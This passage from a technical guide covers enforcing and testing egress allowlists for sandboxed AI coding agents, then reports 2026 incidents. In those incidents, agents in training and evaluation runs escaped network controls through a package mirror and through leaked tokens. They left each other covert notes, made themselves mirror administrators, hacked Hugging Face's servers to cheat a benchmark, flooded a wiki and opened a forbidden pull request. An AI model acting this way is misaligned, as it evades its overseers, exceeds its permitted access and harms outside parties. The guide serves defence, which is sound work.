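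The set-up script should therefore install only exact package versions that the company already uses, and it should have no access to secrets. The agent also shouldn't be able to change the script for the next run. According to GitLab's *Agent configuration file syntax*, GitLab reads the file containing the script and the network rules only from the project's default branch. An agent can put a wider allowlist on its own branch, but the list has no effect until someone merges it.

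For the overnight job, set-up can copy the repository, install the current packages and compilers, and download a database for the tests. It can't download the upgrades in advance, because the agent has to try different versions to find out which ones work together. A new release may also depend on a package that the repository has never used, so the agent needs access to some source of packages all night.

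### Reviewing additions and removing them

Lists tend to grow, since a developer who adds a host to get past an error has little reason to remove it later. The University of Cambridge is trying out a remedy that it calls provisional. Its *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* recommends keeping each project's extra domains in a small file beside the code. A new domain then appears in a merge request, where a colleague can question it, instead of only on one engineer's machine. GitLab adds a useful safeguard, which is to require named security reviewers to approve any change to the file.

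Review achieves little if developers can add hosts somewhere else. The products differ in how much control they give administrators:

- GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced in April that organization administrators can stop repositories from adding their own entries. By default, repositories can still add them.
- GitLab's strict mode ignores domains that a project tries to allow but honours those it tries to block. Its flexible mode honours both.
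- Under an organization policy in Docker, only the organization's rules can grant access, though Docker's *Organization policies* says developers can still add their own blocks.
- Claude Code's local sandbox has a managed setting, `allowManagedDomainsOnly`, which makes it ignore domains that developers add. Anthropic's cloud version has no organization-wide list, but an organization owner can create an environment with a standard list and share it.

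Central control can widen an allowlist as well as narrow it. On GitHub, an organization's entries apply to every repository, and no repository can remove them. If forty teams each need a different unusual host and the central list is the only place to add it, every agent can reach all forty. An organization's list should contain only the hosts that every project needs.

Each entry also needs an end date, particularly one added to fix a single problem. The documented settings for GitHub, GitLab and Docker have no field for this. The simplest substitute is to attach the entry to something temporary. Docker can limit a rule to one named sandbox, and Anthropic keeps a separate list for each cloud environment. For an entry in a shared file, the developer can write the owner, reason and end date in a comment and add an automated check that fails after that date. An operator may also need to remove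 an entry during a run. In Anthropic's cloud version, most changes reach existing sessions within about a minute.

### A preset or a list for each project

Vendors offer ready-made lists because finding every host by hand is tedious. The table compares what five products provide.

| Product | Access before anyone changes the settings | Ready-made list | What an entry covers | Limits finer than a host |
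|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud | None for the agent | Choice of none, common dependencies (about 70 domains) or everything | Apparently subdomains too | Read-only methods |
| Copilot cloud agent | GitHub's own hosts and the recommended list | Package and container registries, certificate authorities and browser downloads | Subdomains too | Path, and encrypted or plain HTTP |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Basic infrastructure, such as certificates and Ubuntu packages | One list for each language or set of tools | Subdomains too | Encrypted or plain HTTP; path if the firewall decrypts traffic |
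| Docker Sandboxes | User must choose Open, Balanced or Locked Down | Balanced allows model providers, package managers, code hosts and common cloud services | Many entries are broad wildcards | Port |
| GitLab | GitLab's own hosts and the local machine | About 170 entries, off by default | Apparently one host, unless it has a wildcard | None documented |

A preset allowlist breaks fewer jobs than a hand-written one, and the vendor updates it when a registry moves. Copilot's list has thirteen entries for Python alone. In strict mode, GitHub's Agentic Workflows displays a warning when a workflow lists `pypi.org` and recommends the `python` group instead, because the group is easier to maintain.

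But most of a general preset is useless to any one project. Copilot's list gives a Python project access to Ruby, Haskell and Swift registries. GitLab's list includes `test.pypi.org`, a site for practice uploads. Updates can also widen access without anyone at the company choosing to, as Docker's addition of Azure storage did. GitLab warns that its recommended domains could let data out and should be on only when necessary, in trusted environments. Docker warns that defaults such as `*.googleapis.com` are broad and tells users to remove entries they don't need.

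None of this guidance gives figures for how often presets leak data or project lists break builds, so the choice depends on what a leak could expose. A preset is reasonable for public code on a machine with no secrets. For private code, especially when nobody is watching the agent, the project should have its own list and use the preset only to look up host names. Cambridge's arrangement, in which each project adds domains to Docker's Balanced preset, is a convenient compromise, but adding domains can only widen the preset, so a project that doesn't use Azure storage would still have to block it explicitly.

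Even the strictest allowlist can include a shared host. GitLab always allows the domain of the GitLab server in use, and no one can remove that entry. This poses little risk when a company runs its own server, but on GitLab.com it allows access to a site where strangers also have accounts.

### Approval prompts or a fixed list

Claude Code's local sandbox starts with no permitted domains and prompts the user when a command first needs one. According to Anthropic, the user can refuse, allow the request once, or save the permission. This works fairly well in a short session, because the user knows what the agent is doing and can spot an unrelated host.

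Prompts also have weaknesses. A host name doesn't show whose account the agent will use there, so a request for `github.com` looks the same whether the agent is reading documentation or leaking code. Users approve most prompts anyway, and a saved approval remains in force after the task ends. In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, a classifier reviews the hosts that a command needs, instead of the user. This works when no user is present, but the classifier judges each command separately and may get one wrong, while a fixed rule gives the same result every time.

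For the overnight job, the `allowManagedDomainsOnly` setting blocks unlisted domains without prompting, so the agent gets an error and can try something else. But one missing host may waste the night's run. It makes sense to use prompts during the daytime trial, when the developer can investigate each one, and a fixed list after 7 p.m.

### The list for the overnight job

The company runs a package mirror at `packages.corp.example` and a git server at `git.corp.example`. Besides the forty outside packages, the repository uses one library the company wrote. After the set-up phase and two daytime trials, the developer keeps four entries.

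| Entry | Methods | Why the agent needs it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| `packages.corp.example/pypi/` | `GET`, `HEAD` | To download new releases of outside packages | A release may contain malicious code; the mirror may pass the names of requested packages to PyPI |
| `packages.corp.example/internal/` | `GET`, `HEAD` | To install the company's library | The agent can read any other package stored there |
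| `git.corp.example/team/project.git/` | `GET`, `POST` | To push the finished branch | The agent can push to any branch that the server lets it change |
| The model provider's API host, limited to the path for model calls | `POST` | To run the model, because the harness is inside the virtual machine | The provider receives everything that goes into the prompt |

The two mirror entries are separate because the mirror also serves JavaScript packages, accepts uploads and has an administration page, none of which the agent needs. The mirror has to serve the package files under the same path as its index. Otherwise `pip` would follow a link to an address outside the list and fail to install the package. The developer also asks the mirror's administrator to make the mirror fetch Python packages only from PyPI, since the allowlist doesn't control where the mirror connects.

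The agent's git server token works only for this repository. It can create branches whose names start with `agent/`, but it can't change the main branch. The model provider needs similar care because anyone can open an account there. An injected instruction could include an attacker's API key and tell the agent to use it to send data to the attacker's account. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends a broker outside the sandbox that adds credentials to approved requests. For requests to the model provider, the broker should also discard any key that the agent supplies. If the company moved the harness outside the virtual machine, it could remove the model provider from the allowlist.

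The developer rejects two requests from the trial log. The agent asked for `github.com` because many packages publish their release notes there, but allowing it would let the agent upload the repository to any account. Instead, the set-up script downloads the release notes for the forty packages into a read-only folder. These notes may still contain injected instructions, but an agent that follows them has fewer places to send anything.

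The other rejected request came from a test that downloads a sample file from Amazon's storage service. Allowing `*.s3.amazonaws.com`, as the developer first considered, would permit connections to every customer's storage. Allowing only the exact host name would be safer, but the file never changes, so the set-up script fetches it once and the test reads the local copy.

The list applies only to this virtual machine, which the host deletes at 8 a.m., so nobody has to remember to remove the entries. If an upgrade brings in a new package during the night, its release notes won't be in the folder, but the agent can download the package from the mirror and read its source code. If that isn't enough, the agent has instructions to keep the old version and explain why in the branch.

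## Enforcing an egress allowlist and testing it

The overnight agent's four-entry allowlist has no effect until a program outside the sandbox checks every outgoing request against it. The sandbox must also have no other route to the network, and the developer can only check this by trying to bypass the program from inside the sandbox.

### One request, from the command to the outside

Suppose the agent runs `pip` to fetch a new release from `packages.corp.example`. In the stricter designs that Anthropic describes, the sandbox has no network route of its own. On Linux, the sandbox runtime gives commands a separate network namespace, a private set of network connections that the kernel keeps apart from the host's. A virtual machine can run with no external network interface at all. The only exit is a local channel to a proxy on the host, and the request takes these steps:

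1. `pip` reads its proxy setting, which names a port on its own machine.
2. A relay program listening on that port passes the traffic through the channel to the proxy.
3. `pip` sends the proxy a `CONNECT` request containing the host name and port it wants to reach.
4. The proxy compares the name with the allowlist. If it finds a match, it connects to the host and passes encrypted data in both directions. Otherwise it returns an error, such as code 403, and the download fails.

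On a machine with an ordinary network connection, programs can ignore proxy settings, as they can in Wiesen's Windows prototype. Anthropic says most tools follow them, including `curl`, `pip`, `npm` and `git`, but the `fetch()` function in Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript, ignores them by default. So a test script could accidentally bypass the proxy.

*I sandboxed my coding agents. Now I control their network*, by a developer at the software consultancy INNOQ, describes closing this gap in a virtual machine (VM) on a Mac. The developer ran Squid, a widely used proxy, on the host and pointed the VM's proxy settings at it. Firewall rules inside the VM then dropped all outgoing traffic except to the proxy, local containers and DNS servers. To test the rules, the developer ran `curl` with its proxy settings turned off and confirmed that it couldn't reach the internet.

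Firewall rules inside a virtual machine work only if the agent can't change them, so INNOQ warns that only the administrator account should be able to edit them. In Docker Sandboxes, the agent has administrator rights inside its machine, so it could change such rules. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, the proxy runs on the host and receives all outgoing TCP traffic, the kind that web requests normally use. It can work as a transparent proxy, which accepts connections from programs that aren't configured to use a proxy. Docker blocks ICMP, which `ping` uses, and turns off UDP, an alternative to TCP, by default.

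The overnight developer should likewise put the rules on the host. They should also check local sockets, because one may connect to a program outside the sandbox that has network access. In Claude Code on Linux, the filter that blocks new local socket connections is an optional component, and a panel shows whether it is present.

### What the proxy can read

In the steps above, the proxy receives the host name and port and can measure how much data passes, but HTTPS hides the path, method and contents of each request. The proxy also doesn't verify the host name that the requesting program supplies. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may exploit this to reach unlisted hosts through domain fronting, in which the visible host name differs from the real destination. Claude Code's built-in proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so Anthropic advises operators who need a stronger guarantee to supply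 a proxy that does.

A decrypting proxy presents the sandbox with its own certificate for `packages.corp.example`, reads the request, and makes a second encrypted connection to the real server. It can then check the request's path and method or search its contents for secrets. `pip` will accept the substitute certificate only if it trusts the certificate authority that signed it, so the operator has to install that authority's certificate in the sandbox.

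Much of the work of decrypting traffic comes from some tools keeping their own lists of trusted certificate authorities, because each tool has to be handled separately. INNOQ's developer rejected decryption for this reason. On macOS, tools written in Go, such as GitHub's `gh`, may fail certificate checks inside Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic's workaround for anyone using a decrypting proxy is a setting called `enableWeakerNetworkIsolation`.

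Decryption also makes the proxy a target, because it handles source code and credentials in readable form. Anyone who steals the authority's private key can impersonate any website to the machines that trust the authority. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a sensible way to limit the damage. Cloudflare creates a separate, short-lived authority for each sandbox, so a stolen key would work against only one sandbox for a short time. It keeps each private key in a helper process outside the sandbox.

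The overnight list restricts paths and methods, so a proxy that can read only host names can't apply it. The developer therefore has the proxy decrypt traffic to the mirror and the git server. Traffic to the model provider needs no decryption if the harness is Claude Code, because the `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` setting makes it send model requests to the proxy in readable form. The proxy checks the path, replaces any key in the request with the company's own, and forwards the request to the provider over an encrypted connection.

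### Credentials that stay outside the sandbox

The overnight agent has to use the git token but shouldn't read it, so a proxy that can change requests can add the token. In Cloudflare's version, a small program outside the sandbox adds the token to each request. The program can use a different token for each sandbox, and when the operator replaces a token, the next request uses the new one.

Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) compares this with two older methods. The simplest is to put an ordinary API token in an environment variable, but the operator has to trust the sandbox not to leak the token and keep replacing it. The other uses a workload identity token, which proves which job is running and which the job exchanges for a very short-lived access token, but many services don't accept identity tokens.

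The operator can also keep credentials outside without decrypting anything by giving the agent a custom tool that accepts a limited set of commands and runs them from outside the sandbox. In Anthropic's example, a git tool passes the agent's commands to a proxy on the host, which adds the authentication. Someone has to write and maintain a tool for each service, though.

Products differ in how they handle credentials. Docker adds credentials for AI services only to requests from programs configured to use its proxy, not to traffic that its transparent proxy intercepts. By default, it also connects the sandbox to the user's SSH agent, a program that holds private keys and signs things with them on request. The keys never enter the sandbox, but any process there can request a signature and use it to log in to another machine as the user. Processes inside GitLab's sandbox can still read the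 access token and other variables that a job needs.

Keeping a credential outside the agent's environment keeps it from being stolen, but the agent can still misuse it. Cloudflare's sample program adds the token to every request for `github.com`, including requests caused by a prompt injection. The overnight proxy should therefore add the git token only to requests for the one repository, and the token should grant access only to that repository.

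### Name lookups need their own rule

A DNS lookup can leave the sandbox even when no connection follows, and a program can put data into the name it looks up. NVIDIA advises using only trusted resolvers, but this isn't enough unless the resolver also refuses names that aren't on the allowlist, because resolvers normally forward queries for unfamiliar names. INNOQ's firewall allows lookups through any DNS server, and its developer lists this as something still to fix.

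The simplest solution is to have no DNS in the sandbox. A program that uses a proxy sends it the host name, so the proxy can do the lookup. However, some programs look up a name before they connect, and they fail under this arrangement. Docker gives them a resolver inside the sandbox that applies the same network policy as the proxy. A filtering resolver can still have flaws. In September 2026, for example, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the company's DNS filtering.

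The owner of a permitted domain could also change its DNS record to point to a machine inside the company, an attack known as DNS rebinding. Codex looks up each name before allowing a connection and blocks the connection if the lookup fails or returns a private address. OpenAI describes this check as best-effort, since the record could change between the check and the connection. To prevent that, the proxy would have to connect to the same address it checked.

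Codex normally blocks private addresses and the local machine. OpenAI advises users who need one local service to add a rule for that service alone. The setting `allow_local_binding` allows broader access to private addresses. OpenAI turns it on in the published sample of its own configuration, where a comment explains only that it lets Codex use `localhost`. Anyone who copies the sample may expose more internal services than they expect.

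### Tools that the allowlist doesn't cover

A network filter around the whole virtual machine covers every program in it, but a sandbox around individual shell commands leaves the agent's other tools free to connect. Claude Code's command sandbox does not cover the Read tool, local MCP servers or WebFetch, the built-in tool that retrieves web pages. WebFetch follows separate permission rules, so an operator has to maintain two lists of domains.

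Shell commands listed in the `excludedCommands` setting also run outside Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic suggests listing `docker`, which doesn't work in the sandbox, and Go tools such as `gh` and `terraform` when they fail certificate checks on a Mac. All of these routinely contact other machines, so excluding them removes the network limit from programs that particularly need one. An organization can't lock the setting, because developers can always add commands to it.

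Codex has a separate control for web search. By default, web search uses an index that OpenAI maintains and doesn't fetch live pages, but it switches to live results if the user gives Codex full access. OpenAI's staff can use only the index. They can run a few commands outside the sandbox without approval, including some that read pull requests through `gh`, so the sandbox's network rules presumably don't apply to those commands.

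With Docker Sandboxes, an MCP server that a user registers to run locally runs on the host, outside the virtual machine and its network limits. GitLab's sandbox covers the agent's whole job, so it blocks connections to external MCP servers named in a repository's settings. GitLab's *Duo Workflow Flows should gracefully skip repo-level MCP configuration in sandbox mode* describes how jobs then keep trying to connect and fill their logs with errors, which is a much smaller problem than an unfiltered connection.

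For the overnight job, the harness and all its local tools run inside the virtual machine, so the host's proxy covers them. Traffic from tools that the model provider runs on its own servers, such as web search, doesn't pass through the proxy, so the developer turns those tools off.

### When the sandbox doesn't start

GitLab calls an agent's automated job a flow. A flow runs in the sandbox only if its container image includes Anthropic's sandbox runtime, the job runs on a GitLab runner (a machine that executes jobs), and the job has permission to create namespaces. If any condition isn't met, the flow by default runs without a sandbox and can contact anything the runner can reach. The only sign of this is a warning in the job log.

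A project can lose its allowlist without any change to the network settings if it uses a custom image that lacks the runtime. For example, it might switch to a smaller Python image to save time.

GitLab 19.6 added a setting called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", which makes the job fail instead of continuing without a sandbox. The setting applies to every project in a group, and no project can turn it off. But it detects the sandbox by looking for a command called `srt` in the job, and a project with a custom image or set-up script controls which program has that name. GitLab acknowledges that it can't guarantee isolation in those projects, and suggests a firewall on the runner's host, which would still limit a job that had no sandbox.

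Claude Code also fails open by default. The settings `failIfUnavailable` and `allowUnsandboxedCommands`, described earlier with the file limits, can prevent this. Anthropic recommends that organizations put both in their managed settings, which developers cannot override.

In Codex, one setting turns on network access and another routes that traffic through the proxy. If only the proxy is on, the network stays off, but if only network access is on, commands have unrestricted access. A developer who turns on network access first, planning to write the allowlist later, leaves the network open in the meantime.

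In INNOQ's virtual machine, the firewall rules disappeared after a reboot. Making them persistent interfered with Docker's own rules, so the developer wrote a small service to load them after Docker starts. If loading fails, a flashing red warning appears in the terminal. The developer also tried cutting off the network on failure, but this made the machine unusable because its terminal works over the network. Nobody is likely to see a terminal warning during an overnight run, so the start-up script for those runs should check the rules and exit without launching the agent if they are missing.

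A sandbox without a network route doesn't need this check, because every request fails if its proxy crashes. The drawback is lost work. On June 3, 2026, flows with GitLab's default configuration stopped starting whenever the sandbox was on. According to GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026), a change to that configuration had caused the failures, and the sandbox's proxy didn't support WebSocket connections, which keep a two-way channel open. Such failures may tempt an operator to turn the sandbox off.

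### What GitLab's own test found

A GitLab employee built a test called Sandbox Probe to check whether the documented rules match what happens. The agent that starts the test only runs two fixed scripts and posts their output. It doesn't choose the checks or interpret the results, so it can't skip or misreport a check.

The first line of the report shows whether the sandbox was active. It is followed by fourteen checks of the configuration, file writes and network access. The script tries each of five domains in three ways, including encrypted and plain requests, in both flexible and strict mode.

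| Domain | Flexible mode | Strict mode | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gitlab.com` | Allowed | Allowed | Always permitted |
| `registry.npmjs.org` | Allowed | Allowed | On the recommended list |
| `pypi.org` | Blocked | Blocked | On the recommended list, but the project denies it |
| `example.com` | Allowed | Blocked | Only the project allows it |
| `httpbin.org` | Blocked | Blocked | On no list |

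GitLab reports that all fourteen results matched expectations in both modes on October 16, 2026, and again in flexible mode on November 17. The last domain is the most informative because a test of only permitted hosts would also pass with no filter.

The probe has gaps, which its author points out. It can't test the rule that hides SSH keys, because the default image has none. It also can't test traffic to the local machine or to private addresses, because that traffic doesn't go through the proxy. The probe therefore doesn't cover a company's internal services, which an agent on the company network may well be able to reach. It also makes only ordinary requests, so a perfect score is evidence that the configuration works as documented, but much weaker evidence that it would stop a determined attacker.

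### A test plan for the overnight job

The developer also needs a small web server outside the company's network, at `egress-test.example`. The company owns the domain and runs its DNS server, so it can see whatever arrives. The developer can tell from the outside server's log whether a request got out. An error message inside the sandbox isn't enough to tell, because the request may have left successfully and only the reply been lost.

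| Test from inside the sandbox | Expected result | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Download a known package from `packages.corp.example/pypi/` | Success | The proxy or its certificate is broken, so the refusals below prove little |
| Request the mirror's administration page | Proxy refuses | Path rules aren't working |
| Send a harmless `POST` request to the Python package path | Proxy refuses | Method rules aren't working |
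| Request a page from `egress-test.example` | Proxy refuses; nothing in the server's log | The allowlist isn't in force |
| Connect to the test server's numeric address with proxy settings off | Connection fails; nothing in the server's log | The sandbox has a direct route out |
| Look up a new, unlisted name under `egress-test.example` | Lookup fails; nothing in the DNS server's log | Lookups can leave the sandbox |
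| Open the company wiki, an internal service that isn't on the list | Refusal or failed connection | Private addresses bypass the filter |
| Search the environment variables and git settings for the real token | Not found | The credential is inside the sandbox |
| Stop the proxy and repeat the package download | Download fails | The limit fails open |

The lookup test needs a new name each time because a resolver may answer a repeated query from its cache without contacting the company's DNS server.

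The developer repeats the network tests with every tool the agent has. For the overnight agent, these are a shell command, a Python script that the test suite starts, and the harness's built-in web tool. An agent with MCP servers needs the same tests through each server. The permitted download should work from any tool that can make it, and the forbidden requests should fail from every tool. With the built-in web tool, the developer also checks the proxy's log for the refusal, because the model may have declined to make the request. OpenAI's `codex sandbox` command runs any program under Codex's restrictions without involving the model, which is convenient for the shell tests but doesn't test Codex's web search.

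The developer should repeat the tests after any change to the allowlist, harness, image, proxy or host. INNOQ's rules disappeared after a reboot, and a configuration change broke GitLab's flows. The tests should also run after set-up ends. Cloudflare, for example, lets an operator open the network for installation and close it afterwards without restarting the sandbox, so a test during set-up would check the wrong rules. On the overnight job, a script runs the full set after set-up and launches the agent only if every result is as expected.

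### What to log and what should raise an alarm

The proxy should record every request it allows or refuses, with the time, sandbox, destination, amount of data sent and rule applied. If it decrypts traffic, it can also record the method and path, but it should remove credentials first. The resolver should log its queries in the same way. Both logs should be stored on the host, where the agent can't edit them.

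Recording the rule that blocked a request is useful because error messages often omit it. GitLab's proxy returns the same message for a deliberately denied domain and for one that isn't on any list. Squid marks refused requests with `TCP_DENIED`, which makes them easy to find.

An operator can rarely tell from a network log why a request happened, so they need the harness's log as well. Codex can export a record of prompts, tool calls, approvals and proxy decisions, though the export is off by default and omits prompt text unless the user asks for it. OpenAI's security team turns on both the export and the prompt text. When the team's monitoring software flags unusual activity on a computer, an AI system reads the Codex log to find the original request and what the agent did next. Team members then review the AI's analysis and judge whether the agent behaved normally, made a harmless mistake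 or did something that needs investigation.

Codex sends its records in batches, with any left over sent when it shuts down. If the host kills the harness at the end of a time budget, the last batch may never arrive, and the proxy's log may be the only record of the final minutes of the run.

Single refusals are too common to wake anyone for. Many are harmless usage reports, and the developer can go through them in the morning. A few events should never occur in a healthy run and deserve an immediate alarm:

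- The sandbox reports that it is inactive, or the proxy or resolver stops.
- Any request reaches the outside test server after the agent has started.
- The host sees a direct connection attempt that bypasses the proxy, unless the daytime trial traced the same attempt to a harmless tool.
- The resolver receives a run of long, varied names under one unlisted domain.
- A request to the model provider contains a key that the company didn't issue.
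- The agent sends far more data to the git server than the repository's size can explain.

Nobody is awake to respond to the alarm, so the host should automatically cut the virtual machine's network connection and pause the machine. It should also cancel the 8 a.m. deletion so that the developer can examine the disk and memory.

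## How an agent's effects get past an egress allowlist

An allowlist can pass every test in the plan above and still let an agent affect machines outside the sandbox. A permitted service may publish whatever the agent sends it, or have a flaw that lets the agent use its internet connection. The agent may bypass the list through domain name lookups or another channel. Or the list may never have been switched on, although everyone involved believes it is working. AI companies reported all of these in 2026.

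### Permitted services that accept writing

In spring 2026, some of OpenAI's research sandboxes could read web pages through WebCache, an internal service that OpenAI used to control the sandboxes' internet access centrally. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes how agents got around those controls on May 26, in a training job that OpenAI considers unrelated to the July attack. The agents were looking for a file on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets. They found six access tokens that the site's users had exposed online, and WebCache passed on the agents' requests to write to the site. Hugging Face also hosts small web applications, so one agent published an application there that forwarded requests to other sites.

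The agents first requested the file from Hugging Face at 19:50 UTC, and by 20:54 they were sending a Google search through their own relay. WebCache's rules then applied only to the connection between the agents and Hugging Face. Hiding the company's own credentials wouldn't have prevented this, because the tokens belonged to strangers and the agents found them without an attacker's help.

Agents can also pass messages through services inside a company. OpenAI gave its agents shared credentials for a package mirror so that they could download software. The credentials also allowed writing, and agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart used the mirror to leave each other notes. OpenAI says they needed no vulnerability to do this. In July, after OpenAI restricted the requests agents could make to the mirror, the agents put their messages in folder names instead. Banning file uploads therefore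 doesn't prevent messages if an agent can still choose some of the text that the service stores and shows to others.

Sometimes agents harm the outside site. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports related traffic from the service that fetches web pages for ChatGPT. Some posts discussed ways around sandbox restrictions. When the wiki's administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, an agent made a backup page whose name started with "ZZZ". Nolan (2026) notes that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it.

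An agent may also post something publicly because it is following a project's instructions. The blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of an agent that had found an improvement on a public benchmark. OpenAI had told the agent to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to open a pull request on GitHub, so the agent got around its sandbox restrictions and opened one. The overnight agent could face the same conflict. Many package maintainers ask anyone who finds a bug to report it publicly, and a report might include lines from the company's private code.

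The remedy is to remove write access wherever the task doesn't need it. A decrypting proxy can allow only `GET` and `HEAD` requests to a host and discard any credential that the company didn't issue. That would have made the six tokens useless, as long as the proxy also looked for them in web addresses. Data can still leave in the address of a read request, so a host where strangers can see incoming requests remains unsafe. OpenAI is adding checks for data theft and unusual traffic volumes on the connections it still approves.

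### The package mirror before the attack

OpenAI had blocked direct internet access from the sandboxes where the Hugging Face incident began. Agents there installed software from Artifactory, JFrog's package mirror, that OpenAI ran on its own servers. The mirror could reach the internet, and many sandboxes logged in to it with the same credentials.

On May 8, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive. It couldn't reach them, so OpenAI had unintentionally given it an impossible task. After a long search for alternatives, the agent tried to make the mirror request outside material. The attempt failed but left a file on the mirror. Four days later, another agent left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and added their own. By May 26, partly by using information from the notes, agents had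 found a flaw that let them make the mirror contact outside hosts.

An agent can get around an egress allowlist by sending a request to an allowed host, which then makes the connection the sandbox would have refused. The sandbox's filter doesn't block the request because its destination is on the allowlist.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent what followed. Around May 26, an internal team noticed the notes and the disallowed internet access. On June 26, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation used another flaw to make themselves administrators of the mirror. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to the evaluation and found that agents were using the mirror to exchange messages and reach other machines. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

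The agents' traffic brought the mirror down on July 4. While restoring it, responders found an unauthorised user account and plugins that could run commands. They took the mirror offline and rebuilt it, removed the shared credentials from new jobs, blocked the functions that agents had abused, and reported the flaw to JFrog. When the evaluations resumed on July 7, the managers responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

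Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI puts it more mildly, saying some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The July repair closed the routes agents had already used. It seems to have worked for those routes, since three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on July 6. But the agents could still reach a complicated program with an internet connection. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt mirror came online, an agent loaded a public bug-tracking page.

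### From the mirror to Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. They guessed that Hugging Face might host the answers. Most of the tasks they discussed had never been solved by any model, and agents that worked longer were more likely to join the discussion. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research and counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, of which 700 took part in the attack (METR, 2026).

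On July 9, an agent that had gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, but the agent then reached the internet through the mirror.

| Date in July | Main events |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the internet through the mirror and set up a new message board |
| 9 | They take over a customer's application on the cloud service Modal, and use leaked credentials to store files in a stranger's account at another company |
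| 10 | They find 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and share them on the board |
| 11 | They upload data files that make Hugging Face's servers reveal credentials, then run commands on those servers |
| 12 | They gain administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers and join its private network |
| 13 | They copy private source code from Hugging Face and regain control of OpenAI's mirror |
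| 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has been attacked |
| 19 | An alert about the mirror leads OpenAI to begin stopping the evaluation |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to controlling machines in several groups. Dubach, who summarises Hugging Face's account, reports 17,613 recorded actions.

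Once the agents had one way out, they added others, passing requests and results through the Modal application, text-sharing sites and a service that takes screenshots of web pages. They also used a permitted destination against Hugging Face by having the servers they had taken over collect commands from a public dataset on Hugging Face's site and leave the results there. An egress allowlist around those servers could have stopped this only by blocking that site or preventing writes to it.

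OpenAI estimates, in hindsight, that the monitoring it has since installed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. In June and early July, its monitoring raised alerts, but the people who read the alerts let the evaluations continue or restarted them.

### What held at Hugging Face

Crosley's *OpenAI's Agent Broke Into Hugging Face to Cheat a Benchmark* reports that Hugging Face's network allowlist kept the agents out of the production database, and that the attack didn't affect any customer-facing models, datasets, applications or packages. OpenAI's event list shows that the agents had credentials for production databases by the afternoon of July 12, so a password check alone might well have let them in. But the agents did get limited results from a database used by the dataset service, through servers they had already taken over.

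Narrow permissions also helped. One agent stole temporary credentials belonging to a single server, which let it inspect that server. Hugging Face's systems denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets.

Agents got past the network protection around the source code. They found a key to Hugging Face's private network and used it to connect the Modal customer's application, which they had taken over on July 9. They could then reach repositories that the network rules had hidden from outsiders. If a rule trusts every machine on a private network, anyone with a key to that network can get past it.

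On July 13, the agents also changed a private repository and opened a draft pull request. Nobody merged the change, but Hugging Face's build system automatically ran their code, which contacted an outside address. The overnight agent's branch carries the same risk.

### Restricting or replacing the mirror

Patching is necessary but slow. Willison (2026) reports that the release notes for one version of Artifactory credit OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities. Even a fully updated program may lack a fix that its developers have already written. While testing its defences in September, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a common compression tool. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had corrected the root cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not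 released a new version.

An operator can also block functions of the mirror that agents don't need. A sandbox that installs Python packages doesn't need to reach the mirror's administration pages, create access tokens, install plugins or upload anything. The overnight allowlist already blocks most of these functions with its path and method rules. Each run should also have its own read-only credential, so that the operator can trace misuse to one run and cancel its access. These measures would not fix a flaw in the download function itself.

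The mirror's own internet access therefore needs a limit that the mirror can't change. In the earlier plan, the developer asked the administrator to make the mirror fetch Python packages only from PyPI. That limit shouldn't be just a setting in the mirror, because OpenAI's agents became administrators of their mirror in the incident. A separate firewall should allow the mirror to contact only `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org`. This would also block uploads to PyPI, which go to a different host. An agent that took over the mirror would then gain very little.

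For a single night's work, disconnecting the mirror is safer still. During the day, the company can copy the recent releases of the forty packages and all their dependencies to a plain file server, then disconnect that server from the internet at 7 p.m. If the agent needs something that isn't there, it keeps the old version. The copies take up some disk space, and the agent may miss a few upgrades. OpenAI eventually went further and removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes.

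OpenAI now also requires two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster's infrastructure. It is adding controls to stop a compromised program from changing its own network boundary. The agents did something similar on July 19, when they created public entry points in OpenAI's cloud and may have exposed internal systems to internet traffic.

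Two layers are independent only if the same flaw or stolen password can't defeat both, so two copies of the same proxy aren't independent. On the overnight job, one layer could be the proxy on the host, and the other could be a firewall run by the company's network team. The firewall would let the host contact only the permitted services, so an agent that broke out of its virtual machine onto the host could still reach only those services.

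### The September escape through name lookups

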